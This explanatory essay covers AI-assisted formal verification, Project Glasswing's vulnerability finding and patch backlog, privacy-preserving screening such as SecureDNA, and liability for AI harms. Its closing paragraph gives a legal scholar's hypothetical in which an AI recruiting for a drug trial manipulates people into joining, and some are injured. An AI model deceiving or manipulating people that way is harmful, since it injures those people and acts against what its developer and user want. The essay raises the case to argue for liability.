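Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property. People write a specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do, and a model of the computer that runs it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones somebody tests. A small program called a proof checker examines each step of the proof and rejects any that doesn't follow.

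The labor required was the traditional obstacle to formal verification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about 435 lines of code per person-year.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI system Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes turning existing fuzz tests into proofs. Fuzz tests feed a program many varied inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that the compiled test programs would exit normally on any input smaller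 than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The work took a few weeks, and Claude patched bugs it found along the way.

The proofs guarantee less than full security for the 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 particular entry points, and a library may have bugs that can't be reached through those. The proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Most personal computers and phones use other processors. A program that gives wrong answers or reveals secrets could still satisfy the proof, because it would exit normally. Where Claude had to change the code first,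 the proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

For these reasons, the contrast between a few weeks and 20 person-years somewhat exaggerates the progress. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proving that a program doesn't crash. But later projects have filled some of the gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. In November, Google researchers used a model of the kind of processor found in phones to prove several security properties of the software library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, including that messages become secure again after certain break-ins. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) say they are the first to connect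 such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used program of this type.

The Signal proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, but a checker can verify them without anyone reading them. They rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, three times as many lines as the seL4 kernel. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. If the specification for a voting program omits the rule that each person votes only once, a flawless proof won't prevent double voting. Their employer sells verification services, but the point holds regardless.

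Organizations also have to adopt verified code. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will reduce the cost of writing specifications and proofs, but says organizational inertia may remain for some time.

### Project Glasswing

Structural defenses take years to spread, and Anthropic decided in April 2026 that defenders needed help sooner. It considered Mythos Preview's hacking ability too dangerous for general release, so it gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. This was meant to create the "adaptation buffer" that Toner describes, a period in which defenders can prepare before a capability spreads.

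The danger was real, though its size is uncertain. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model completed one simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. But Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

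Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means using it in an attack. On about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months).

The practical gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one notable organizations published 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose developers had already used several other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main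 advantage in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save people time.

### Repairs fall behind

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the search had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. By October the total had reached at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

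Outsiders can check only part of this work, mainly the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. The May figures in the table come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). The other figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

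| Count in 2026 | Flaws | Known to be fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to open-source projects by May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All entries in Anthropic's public ledger, early November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| Identified in open-source projects, late November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The two November counts differ too much to measure the same thing. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, used the larger one to argue that Glasswing overwhelms developers with unimpressive findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without appearing in the public ledger. Developers also sometimes release a repair without announcing it, so the true share is probably higher than any of these figures.

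Even on the more favorable count, repairs are slow. If the first and last rows are comparable, Anthropic's count of flaws grew by about 130 a week between May and late November, while developers fixed about 20 a week. At that rate of repair, clearing the existing backlog would take more than four years. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, as did XZ Utils, a compression tool that an impostor sabotaged in 2024. Some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to a press account on longform.social. By contrast, Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, where it has the staff and authority to make changes.

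In a thread that Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth put the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before a fix exists. She gave no source for the figure, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull down such an average. Anthropic plans to adopt a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. A deadline gives developers a reason to hurry, but publishing the details also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

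### When a repair causes the damage

Hurrying to secure software carries its own risks. In November 2026, outages struck Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US air traffic system and the National Security Agency, among others. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and several of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

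The NSA outage has the clearest connection to hurried patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and officials urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency had described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

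The evidence doesn't show that AI caused the whole series of outages, but more patches mean more chances for something to break. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If one fix in 1,000 caused a serious outage, 60 fixes a month would cause one about every 17 months, while 1,200 would cause more than one a month. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials about rushed repairs.

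Sending one repair to everyone is therefore also a weakness, because a faulty repair can break everyone's machines at once. Companies can install an update on a few machines first and watch for trouble, but the rest stay vulnerable in the meantime. Microsoft's defect went unnoticed for months, so a short trial might not have caught it.

### Who gets protected first

Glasswing divided the work of defense among many organizations, but one company decided which ones could take part. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but objects to a private company deciding alone which critical infrastructure gets defended first. If the company overlooks the software in a hospital or a power grid, people who had no say in the decision will suffer the consequences.

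Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in June. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another program into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. This helps more defenders, but Anthropic still sets the conditions of access.

Starting with a few large suppliers can be effective because fixing a flaw in a widely used product protects millions of customers outside the program. It is hard to know how many attacks Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or few of them may have been useful to attackers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) criticized Anthropic in June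 for withholding the details needed to judge its results. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws are unfixed, but an outside body could review how Anthropic chooses participants and whether they fix the flaws they find.

### Models that anyone can run

Small defenders can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, without applying for access or sending private code to another company. This approach suits the search for flaws because many people can check different programs at the same time. Epoch AI reports that the startup AISLE claims even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. However, recognizing a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding one in a large program, and a weaker model may send developers more false alarms.

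Attackers get the same advantages. They can strip out a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't see what they are doing or cut off their access. Expertise also spreads after an attack. Peterson and colleagues point out that less advanced attackers reused parts of Stuxnet, malicious software they could not have built themselves.

Duncan fears cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, but he also accuses a handful of companies of using fear to keep the technology from everyone else. These concerns conflict, because a model that is free for small defenders is also free for attackers. Open models that are better at finding flaws than at exploiting them would favor defenders, but Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploitation, and open models may follow.

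How fast a flaw gets fixed also depends on whether the defender can change the software. The author of a small open-source program can ask a model to find a flaw, write the repair and release it the same day. A town's water utility usually runs equipment that another company built, and it may have no right or ability to change the code. If a model finds a flaw, the utility can disconnect the equipment or ask the manufacturer for a repair, which may never come if the manufacturer isn't liable for damage the flaw causes.

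## Can dangerous activity be checked without watching everyone?

Clean air and well-built software protect people no matter who the attacker is. Where that protection is missing, defenders can sometimes stop a dangerous project early because it needs something other people supply, such as custom-made DNA or thousands of AI chips. The supplier must then learn something about what the customer is doing. Cryptography can limit that disclosure to very little, and a few systems already do this.

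### Three styles of monitoring

Peterson and colleagues distinguish three styles of monitoring. One is top-down surveillance, where an authority watches everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Another is mutual watching, where citizens watch officials as closely as officials watch them. The writer David Brin advocated this in *The Transparent Society* (1998). It could curb abuse, but it would destroy privacy. It also leaves power unequal, since a driver who films a police officer still can't arrest the officer.

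Peterson and colleagues favor automated checks, which their network of watchers would use. Software would look for agreed warning signs, or tripwires, and people would see nothing unless it found one. They think this could avoid both abuse and the loss of privacy, but would be difficult to build.

A bomb-sniffing dog can signal whether a bag contains explosives without its handler seeing the letters or medicines inside. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the dog as an example of structured transparency, which means controlling who can know what, when, and what they can do with it.

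### Why sharing one fact usually reveals more

Trask and colleagues blame three problems for most of the difficulty. The copy problem is that people who receive information can usually do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. Someone who shows a bartender her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her name and address, and she can't cut out the birth date because it would prove nothing without the rest of the card. The recursive oversight problem is that an outside overseer who could prevent misuse would have access to everything and could misuse it too.

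They break structured transparency into five components, which they illustrate with a letter.

| Component | What it provides | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without reading it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work backward from the result to other private facts | Leaving sensitive details out of the text |
| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where the information came from | The signature |
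| Output verification | The recipient can confirm that nobody tampered with the processing | The wax seal |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A safe with a combination lock |

A sixteenth-century diplomat would have recognized all five, but computers can now provide several of them at once, including some combinations that paper can't.

### Calculating with secrets

Secure computation lets people calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three laboratories hold 12, 5 and 9 vials of a regulated toxin and want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own stock. Each splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.

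| | Piece for lab A | Piece for lab B | Piece for lab C | True stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 70 | −33 | −25 | 12 |
| Lab B | −41 | 20 | 26 | 5 |
| Lab C | 16 | 52 | −59 | 9 |
| Sum | 45 | 39 | −58 | 26 |

Each laboratory adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to 26, the correct total, although no laboratory has seen another's stock. Real systems draw the pieces from a very large range, so a single piece reveals nothing about a laboratory's stock.

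The example also shows why output privacy is a separate requirement. If labs B and C share their figures, they can subtract their own stocks from the total of 26 and find that lab A has 12 vials, even though the calculation kept the inputs secret. The usual remedy is to add a small amount of random noise to published totals, which limits what anyone can infer about a single contributor. Secrecy also does not stop a laboratory from lying about its stock, so input verification is needed too.

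A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball and want to convince a color-blind friend that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

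*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains how mathematical tools could let a customer prove to a bartender that she is above the drinking age without showing her name, address or date of birth. The paper applies the same tools to AI. An outside auditor could test a company's model without receiving a copy, and the company's customers could later confirm that they were using the version the auditor had tested.

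Some investigations require reading a particular person's data. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) analyzes transparent decryption, which makes it very hard to do this secretly. People encrypt their data, and several independent trustees each hold a share of the decryption key. An investigator must first record a request in a public log that nobody can erase. The trustees, which are simple automatic programs, use their shares to decrypt the data only after confirming that the request is in the log. People can then check the log to see whether anyone has opened their data.

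Anyone can check mathematically that the company running the log hasn't deleted an entry, so nobody has to take the company's word for it. The trustees still have to be trusted, because if any three of five can unlock the data, three dishonest ones could do it without leaving a trace. The method also exposes bad searches rather than preventing them. And a plotter who checks the log would learn that the police were investigating him, so a system for catching plotters would have to delay publishing some entries. During that delay, nobody could see what officials were doing.

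### How SecureDNA checks an order

The best worked example in biology is SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped design. Companies that make DNA to order want to know whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Customers don't want outsiders to read their orders, which may contain trade secrets. The full list of hazards can't be public either, because attackers could learn what to make from an entry for a newly discovered threat.

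Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how the system compares an order with the list while keeping each from the other side:

1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping fragments, the shortest of them 30 letters long.
2. It converts each fragment to a number and disguises that number with a random value that it doesn't share.
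3. Several key servers apply a secret key to the disguised number. Their operators can't tell what the fragment was.
4. The company's software removes its own random value, which leaves the fragment scrambled by the secret key alone.
5. A separate database holds pieces of dangerous sequences, scrambled with the same key. It compares the two sets and reports any match.

An example with small numbers shows why the company can remove the disguise without spoiling the result. Suppose a fragment becomes the number 7, the company's random value is 3 and the secret key is 5. The company sends 7³, or 343. The key server raises 343 to the fifth power and returns the result. The company takes the cube root, which undoes its own step and leaves 7⁵, or 16,807, the same value the database has stored for the matching hazard. The server received only 343, and the company never learned the key. Anyone could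 work backward from numbers this small, but real systems use a kind of arithmetic that makes this practically impossible.

The key never has to exist in one place. If the key is 5, one server can hold a share of 2 and another a share of 3. Each raises 343 to the power of its share, and multiplying the results gives 343⁵. SecureDNA uses a more flexible scheme that needs only a set number of the servers, for example three of five. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three of them before the next change.

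Scrambling without a secret key wouldn't keep orders private, because anyone who obtained a scrambled order could scramble all the known virus sequences and look for matches. The key servers prevent this by limiting how many fragments anyone can scramble.

| Who | What they can learn | What they can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA company | The order, and whether it matches a hazard | The rest of the hazard list |
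| Operators of the key servers | That someone is checking fragments | What the fragments are |
| The database operator | The order's length, which entries it matches, and possibly whether it overlaps with other orders | The DNA letters in the order or in the list |

The company still reads the order, since it has to make the DNA. If the order matches an entry on the list, the company refuses it unless the customer has a digital permit from a biosafety officer. The company also receives a signed and dated receipt showing which version of the list it used, so it can later prove that it checked.

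Baum and colleagues ran the system on 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for real customers. It would have refused 0.41 percent of the genes. The researchers found that every one of these came from a hazard or a close relative of one, so none was a random false alarm. They estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would get an initial refusal, compared with the 8 million false alarms in the earlier example of screening everyone on Earth. The number is so much smaller because software can look for an exact match to a stretch of a dangerous virus, which it can't do for a dangerous intention.

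Testing the system on ordinary orders can show how often it inconveniences honest customers, but gives little evidence of how often it would catch a determined attacker. The researchers also tested it on sequences from regulated organisms and on lightly disguised ones, but a real adversary would be harder to catch. Baum and colleagues expect the list to become gradually less effective as AI tools design new proteins that may not resemble anything on it. The system also can't screen orders from suppliers that don't use it, so adoption and law matter as much as the mathematics.

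In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in how parts of the system confirm each other's identity, which a later version fixed. They did not break the cryptography. They also point out that one foundation generates the key, issues the master certificates and releases the software. That foundation therefore holds ultimate authority over the system, even though several servers share the daily work.

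### Sixteen million phones

Exposure-notification apps were the largest public test of privacy-preserving checks. During the Covid pandemic, phones running such an app broadcast random codes over Bluetooth and stored the codes of phones nearby. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app alerted people whose phones had been close for long enough. The alert didn't identify the infected person, and no central database recorded who had met whom.

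*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) covers the app for England and Wales from its launch in September 2020 through December. About 16.5 million people, or 28 percent of the population, used it regularly. If users and nonusers mixed at random, both people would have had the app in only about 8 percent of encounters (0.28 × 0.28), so it would have missed most of them.

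The researchers estimated the app's effect in two ways. They modeled it from the number of alerts, the chance that an alerted person was infected, how quickly the alert arrived, and how well people quarantined. They also compared neighboring districts that had similar case rates before the launch, to see whether those where more people used the app went on to have fewer cases.

| Method | Cases prevented | Range | Deaths prevented |
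|---|---|---|---|
| Model of how the app works | 284,000 | 108,000 to 450,000 | 4,200 |
| Comparison of districts | 594,000 | 317,000 to 914,000 | 8,700 |

About 1.9 million cases were recorded in the same period, so by these estimates the app prevented 13 to 24 percent of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

Nobody assigned the app to districts at random, and people who install such an app may also be more careful in other ways. The model avoids that problem but depends on an uncertain assumption that quarantine prevented 61 percent of transmission. In surveys at the time, the share of people following the rules properly ranged from 11 percent to more than 80 percent. The best evidence that the app itself had an effect came by accident, when a change in its settings in late October 2020 nearly tripled the number of alerts per case. The app's estimated effect then rose by a factor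 of 2.4 to 2.8, according to Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*. They estimate that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

The privacy protections made all of this harder to establish. In *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), one of the researchers wrote that they had very little data to work with. They could compare districts only because the app asked users for the first half of their postcode, which identifies a district but not a house. Designers of a private system have to decide in advance what evidence evaluators will need, because data the system doesn't collect can't be recovered later.

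The alerts also led many uninfected people to stay home unnecessarily. Only about 6 percent of the 1.7 million alerts in the first three months led to a reported positive test, though some of the other recipients were infected and never took a test. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes complaints about lost income after mistaken alerts. When alerts surged in the summer of 2021, newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic", and the number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million by late September.

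The app could still help without all those missing users because each prevented infection did a little good, no matter who prevented it. But it would be useless against someone planning an attack, who could leave the phone at home. To catch such a person, the check has to be attached to something they need for the attack.

### A weekly permit for AI chips

For advanced AI, the check could be built into the chips. Under Buterin's plan for an emergency pause, industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no ties to a military. A small trusted component in each chip would check for the bodies' digital signatures, which would be the same for every chip. For more assurance, the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that nobody could secretly give a favored user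 a separate set.

Under this scheme, the bodies wouldn't learn who owned a chip or what it was computing, because the chip receives a message and doesn't have to send one back. But Buterin also wants random inspections to confirm that the hardware is genuine, and inspectors would learn where some of the chips were.

For the same reason, the signatures couldn't stop just one dangerous project. They would shut down cancer research and bioweapon design together, along with any AI that was helping to defend computer networks. They also wouldn't affect consumer hardware, chips made before the rule took effect, or chips whose owners had disabled the component. The proposal is an emergency measure, and it has to be used before a dangerous system can run on the hardware it can't stop.

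Requiring all three signatures lets any one body start a pause, but it also means that bribing, hacking or threatening one body could stop the world's AI industry. If each body has a 2 percent chance a year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 6 percent a year. Requiring only two signatures would cut this to about 0.1 percent, but a justified pause would then need two bodies to refuse at the same time. Buterin doesn't say who the three bodies should be. A government that controlled one of them couldn't use it to spy on a rival or cut off a single country, but it could threaten to cut off everyone.

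### Surveillance with guarantees

DNA screening and chip permits each cover one bottleneck. Drexler and Nielsen have both asked whether a much broader system could find many kinds of threats and still protect freedom.

Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", sketches such a system in *Security without Dystopia*. AI programs would search rich collections of raw data inside a sealed computing environment, and could report only evidence of specific threats. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about particular cases, and only questions of approved kinds. Strong evidence would unlock more information, much as a court order does now, and sensitive steps would need permission from several parties. He points out that rivals have accepted partial transparency before. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of each other's missile sites,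 with limits on how often inspectors came and what they could look at.

A limit on the number of questions investigators can ask blocks mass surveillance. If investigators in a country of 50 million people could examine 5,000 a year, they would reach one person in 10,000. But 5,000 is enough to cover every member of parliament and several thousand journalists and activists. The limit doesn't control whom the state investigates, so protecting people from being targeted depends mostly on the rules about which questions are permitted.

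False alarms would be a problem here too. An AI that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of innocent people would report 50,000 of them in that country, ten times as many as investigators could follow up. The raw data would also have to be stored, so anyone who took control of the sealed environment would have all of it. Drexler acknowledges that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such systems grow.

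Nielsen's version, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", is more an aim than a design. The system would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with proofs where possible and robust practical safeguards elsewhere. He doesn't expect a mathematical proof about the real world.

He is optimistic because hardly anyone has tried. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, and their builders have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. He is also surprised that the NSA and the big technology companies don't seem to have hurt people more. Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about most citizens.

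The comparison between Apple and the Stasi is weaker than it looks. Apple can't imprison anyone, as Nielsen notes, and it operates among courts, competitors and a free press, none of which constrained the Stasi. The restraint may therefore come from the surrounding society rather than from how the companies handle data. If so, a system built in a less free country would lack it. Nielsen also remarks that surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does, which is a difficulty for a decentralized defense.

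### Who sets the tripwires?

In each of these systems, someone has to decide what counts as a warning sign. Trask and colleagues say their tools can enforce an ideal flow of information, but they ask "ideal for whom?" and describe the tools as morally agnostic. The method that compares DNA orders with a secret list of viruses could also compare private messages with a secret list of banned pamphlets, keeping each message private unless it matched.

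Secrecy makes this worse, because people can't tell whether someone has added an entry to a hidden list for political or commercial reasons. But a public list would let attackers see what to avoid. SecureDNA's design would even let scientists add a new threat without the other contributors learning what it was. The danger is modest for DNA, because a customer whose harmless order is refused can complain and show experts the sequence. It is much greater when a match leads to a police file that the person never hears about.

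Publishing the list's categories and hiding only the details would help. Independent bodies could be required to approve each new entry, and outside auditors could test the list with harmless samples to see what it flags. Neither these safeguards nor cryptography can settle the political question of which categories belong on the list.

### ThinThread

Even a well-chosen tripwire lasts only if the institution that runs it keeps it in place. In the late 1990s William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and his colleagues built a system called ThinThread. Peterson and colleagues cite it as an early experiment with automated checks. It filtered communications for signs of foreign threats and encrypted information about individuals. An analyst could unlock a name only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The Intercept's *Former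 CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports that its developers also expected it to work better than bulk collection, which overwhelms analysts with data.

The NSA canceled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Parts of its analytic software later went into the mass surveillance program Stellar Wind without the privacy protections, according to The Intercept. A 2006 *Baltimore Sun* article, which the blog emptywheel quotes, reported that the president's authorization to analyze Americans' phone records didn't require the agency to protect their identities, so officials saw no need to encrypt them.

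Binney and two colleagues retired that October. They later complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, mainly about waste in Trailblazer, the rival program the NSA had preferred. Just Security's *Hayden, NSA, and the Road to 9/11* calls the resulting report scathing. The report was classified when investigators finished it in December 2004, and the public got a heavily redacted version in 2011. Whether ThinThread would have outperformed Trailblazer is still unsettled, and much of the case for ThinThread comes from the people who built it.

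ThinThread's privacy protections failed because the NSA, the agency they were meant to restrain, was free to remove them. Giving shares of the key to outside trustees would have made it harder to unlock data that was already encrypted, but the NSA controlled the collection equipment and could have started storing new data unencrypted. The protection has to begin before the data reaches the agency. SecureDNA disguises an order on the DNA company's own computer, and the Covid app kept its records on users' phones. To repurpose either one, an official would have to get new software onto other people's machines, and some of those people would probably notice.

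### When there is nothing to check

Bostrom says that whether surveillance can stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether observers can tell them apart from innocent behavior. DNA orders are fairly easy to monitor by all three criteria because they take time to fill, they pass through a company, and a dangerous sequence usually looks different from a harmless one.

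Laboratories can increasingly print DNA on their own machines, however, which can shift the bottleneck from the companies that fill orders to the few dozen manufacturers of those machines. SecureDNA can still check DNA made this way, since its software runs on a $50 computer small enough to build into the machine, but the manufacturer has to install it and prevent the owner from switching it off. The check still works as long as there are only a few dozen manufacturers.

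Checking suppliers or looking for unusual purchases wouldn't reveal someone building Bostrom's hypothetical bomb, which is made of glass, metal and a battery. The only way to detect it would be to watch what people do at home, with sensors in everyone's kitchen. Cryptography could limit who sees the recordings, but everyone would still have to be recorded. Small biological laboratories pose nearly the same problem, as Peterson and colleagues acknowledge.

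They also doubt that today's monitoring is as thorough as people assume. The illegal drug trade moves huge sums around the world despite decades of effort to stop it, and a secret weapons laboratory could use the same smugglers and hidden money. Peterson and colleagues suggest that a society frightened enough of bioterrorism might legalize drugs to cut off those networks' income. They call the idea controversial and leave open how much of the hidden financial system would survive it.

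## What would make developers pay for safety they could skip?

A company that screens DNA orders or rewrites old software bears the whole cost, while other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million a year and prevents an average of $500 million in harm, of which only $10 million would have fallen on the company itself. Installing it leaves everyone else $490 million better off but the company $40 million worse off, so a company that cares only about profit will skip it.

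Governments and donors can make a developer pay for the harm it risks, or they can pay someone to provide the protection. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants AI developers to pay for the harm they cause, but he concedes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that even a developer that expected to pay for all of it would spend too little on safety research, because its competitors could use the results for free.

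### Who should pay for the damage?

If someone uses AI to shut down a power grid, the victims could in principle sue the user, the deployer (the company that offers the AI as a service) or the AI's developer. Buterin considers liability for all three, and also for the owner of any equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe.

| Who pays | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
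| User | Decides exactly how to use the AI | May be poor or anonymous |
| Deployer | Has money and influences how safe the model is | May not exist if people run an open-weight model themselves |
| Developer | Has money and designs the model | Can't control an open-weight model after release |
| Owner of hacked equipment | Usually has money and can secure the equipment | May depend on a supplier to fix it |

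Buterin thinks liability for users gives the best incentives, because users would have reason to choose AI that does what they ask over AI that pursues goals of its own. Keeping liability close to the user also matters for decentralized defense, because making developers liable could lead to private surveillance in place of state surveillance. A developer that has to pay for its customers' crimes has a reason to check their identities, monitor what they do and refuse service to whole regions.

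Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, though. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer does have money, and would demand a product that didn't expose them to lawsuits. He still accepts that someone with enough resources must have a reason to be careful, which points to deployers and developers. Open-weight models complicate this because people can strip out their safeguards. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, might cover those people, since it would count anyone who "substantially modifies" a product as a developer, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

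Liability for hacked equipment would encourage hospitals, power companies and laboratories to tighten their security, whoever the attacker was. But it would also punish victims, including water utilities that can't fix their suppliers' software.

These incentives mostly don't apply to governments. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and liability doesn't solve that problem. Weil adds that the law generally shields governments from lawsuits, and that officials respond more to politics than to costs.

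### Careful but still dangerous

Under current US law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Weil compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large car. By the same logic, a developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

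Weil would hold AI developers strictly liable, as the law already does with people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Developers would pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. In a negligence case, the court has to decide which precautions were reasonable, which is hard when nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe. Under strict liability, the court mainly has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was. The developer, which knows its own system best, decides which precautions are worth taking.

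Weil argues that this wouldn't hold back useful AI, because developers and their customers would pay as long as the benefits exceeded the risks. Whether they would depends on how much of the benefit the developer can charge for. If a model produces $10 in benefits and $1 in harm, but the developer earns only 50 cents, full liability would drive a valuable product off the market.

### Damage no company can pay for

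Strict liability still fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Take a company worth $10 billion whose product has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on removing the risk, although removing it would be worth up to $10 billion to the public. If the possible harm rose to $2 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $100 million.

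A richer company, worth $500 billion, would have an expected loss of $5 billion, half of the expected harm. But much of that value is profit investors hope for, so victims might find little to collect after a catastrophe. A company could also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. These limits matter a great deal if, as Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

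### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money before the catastrophe. When an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. In his example, an AI recruiting patients for a risky drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Their injuries might justify only modest compensation, but the case shows that the system deceives people even when neither its developer nor its user wants it to. The developer would also pay for the risk that such a system could cause a disaster.

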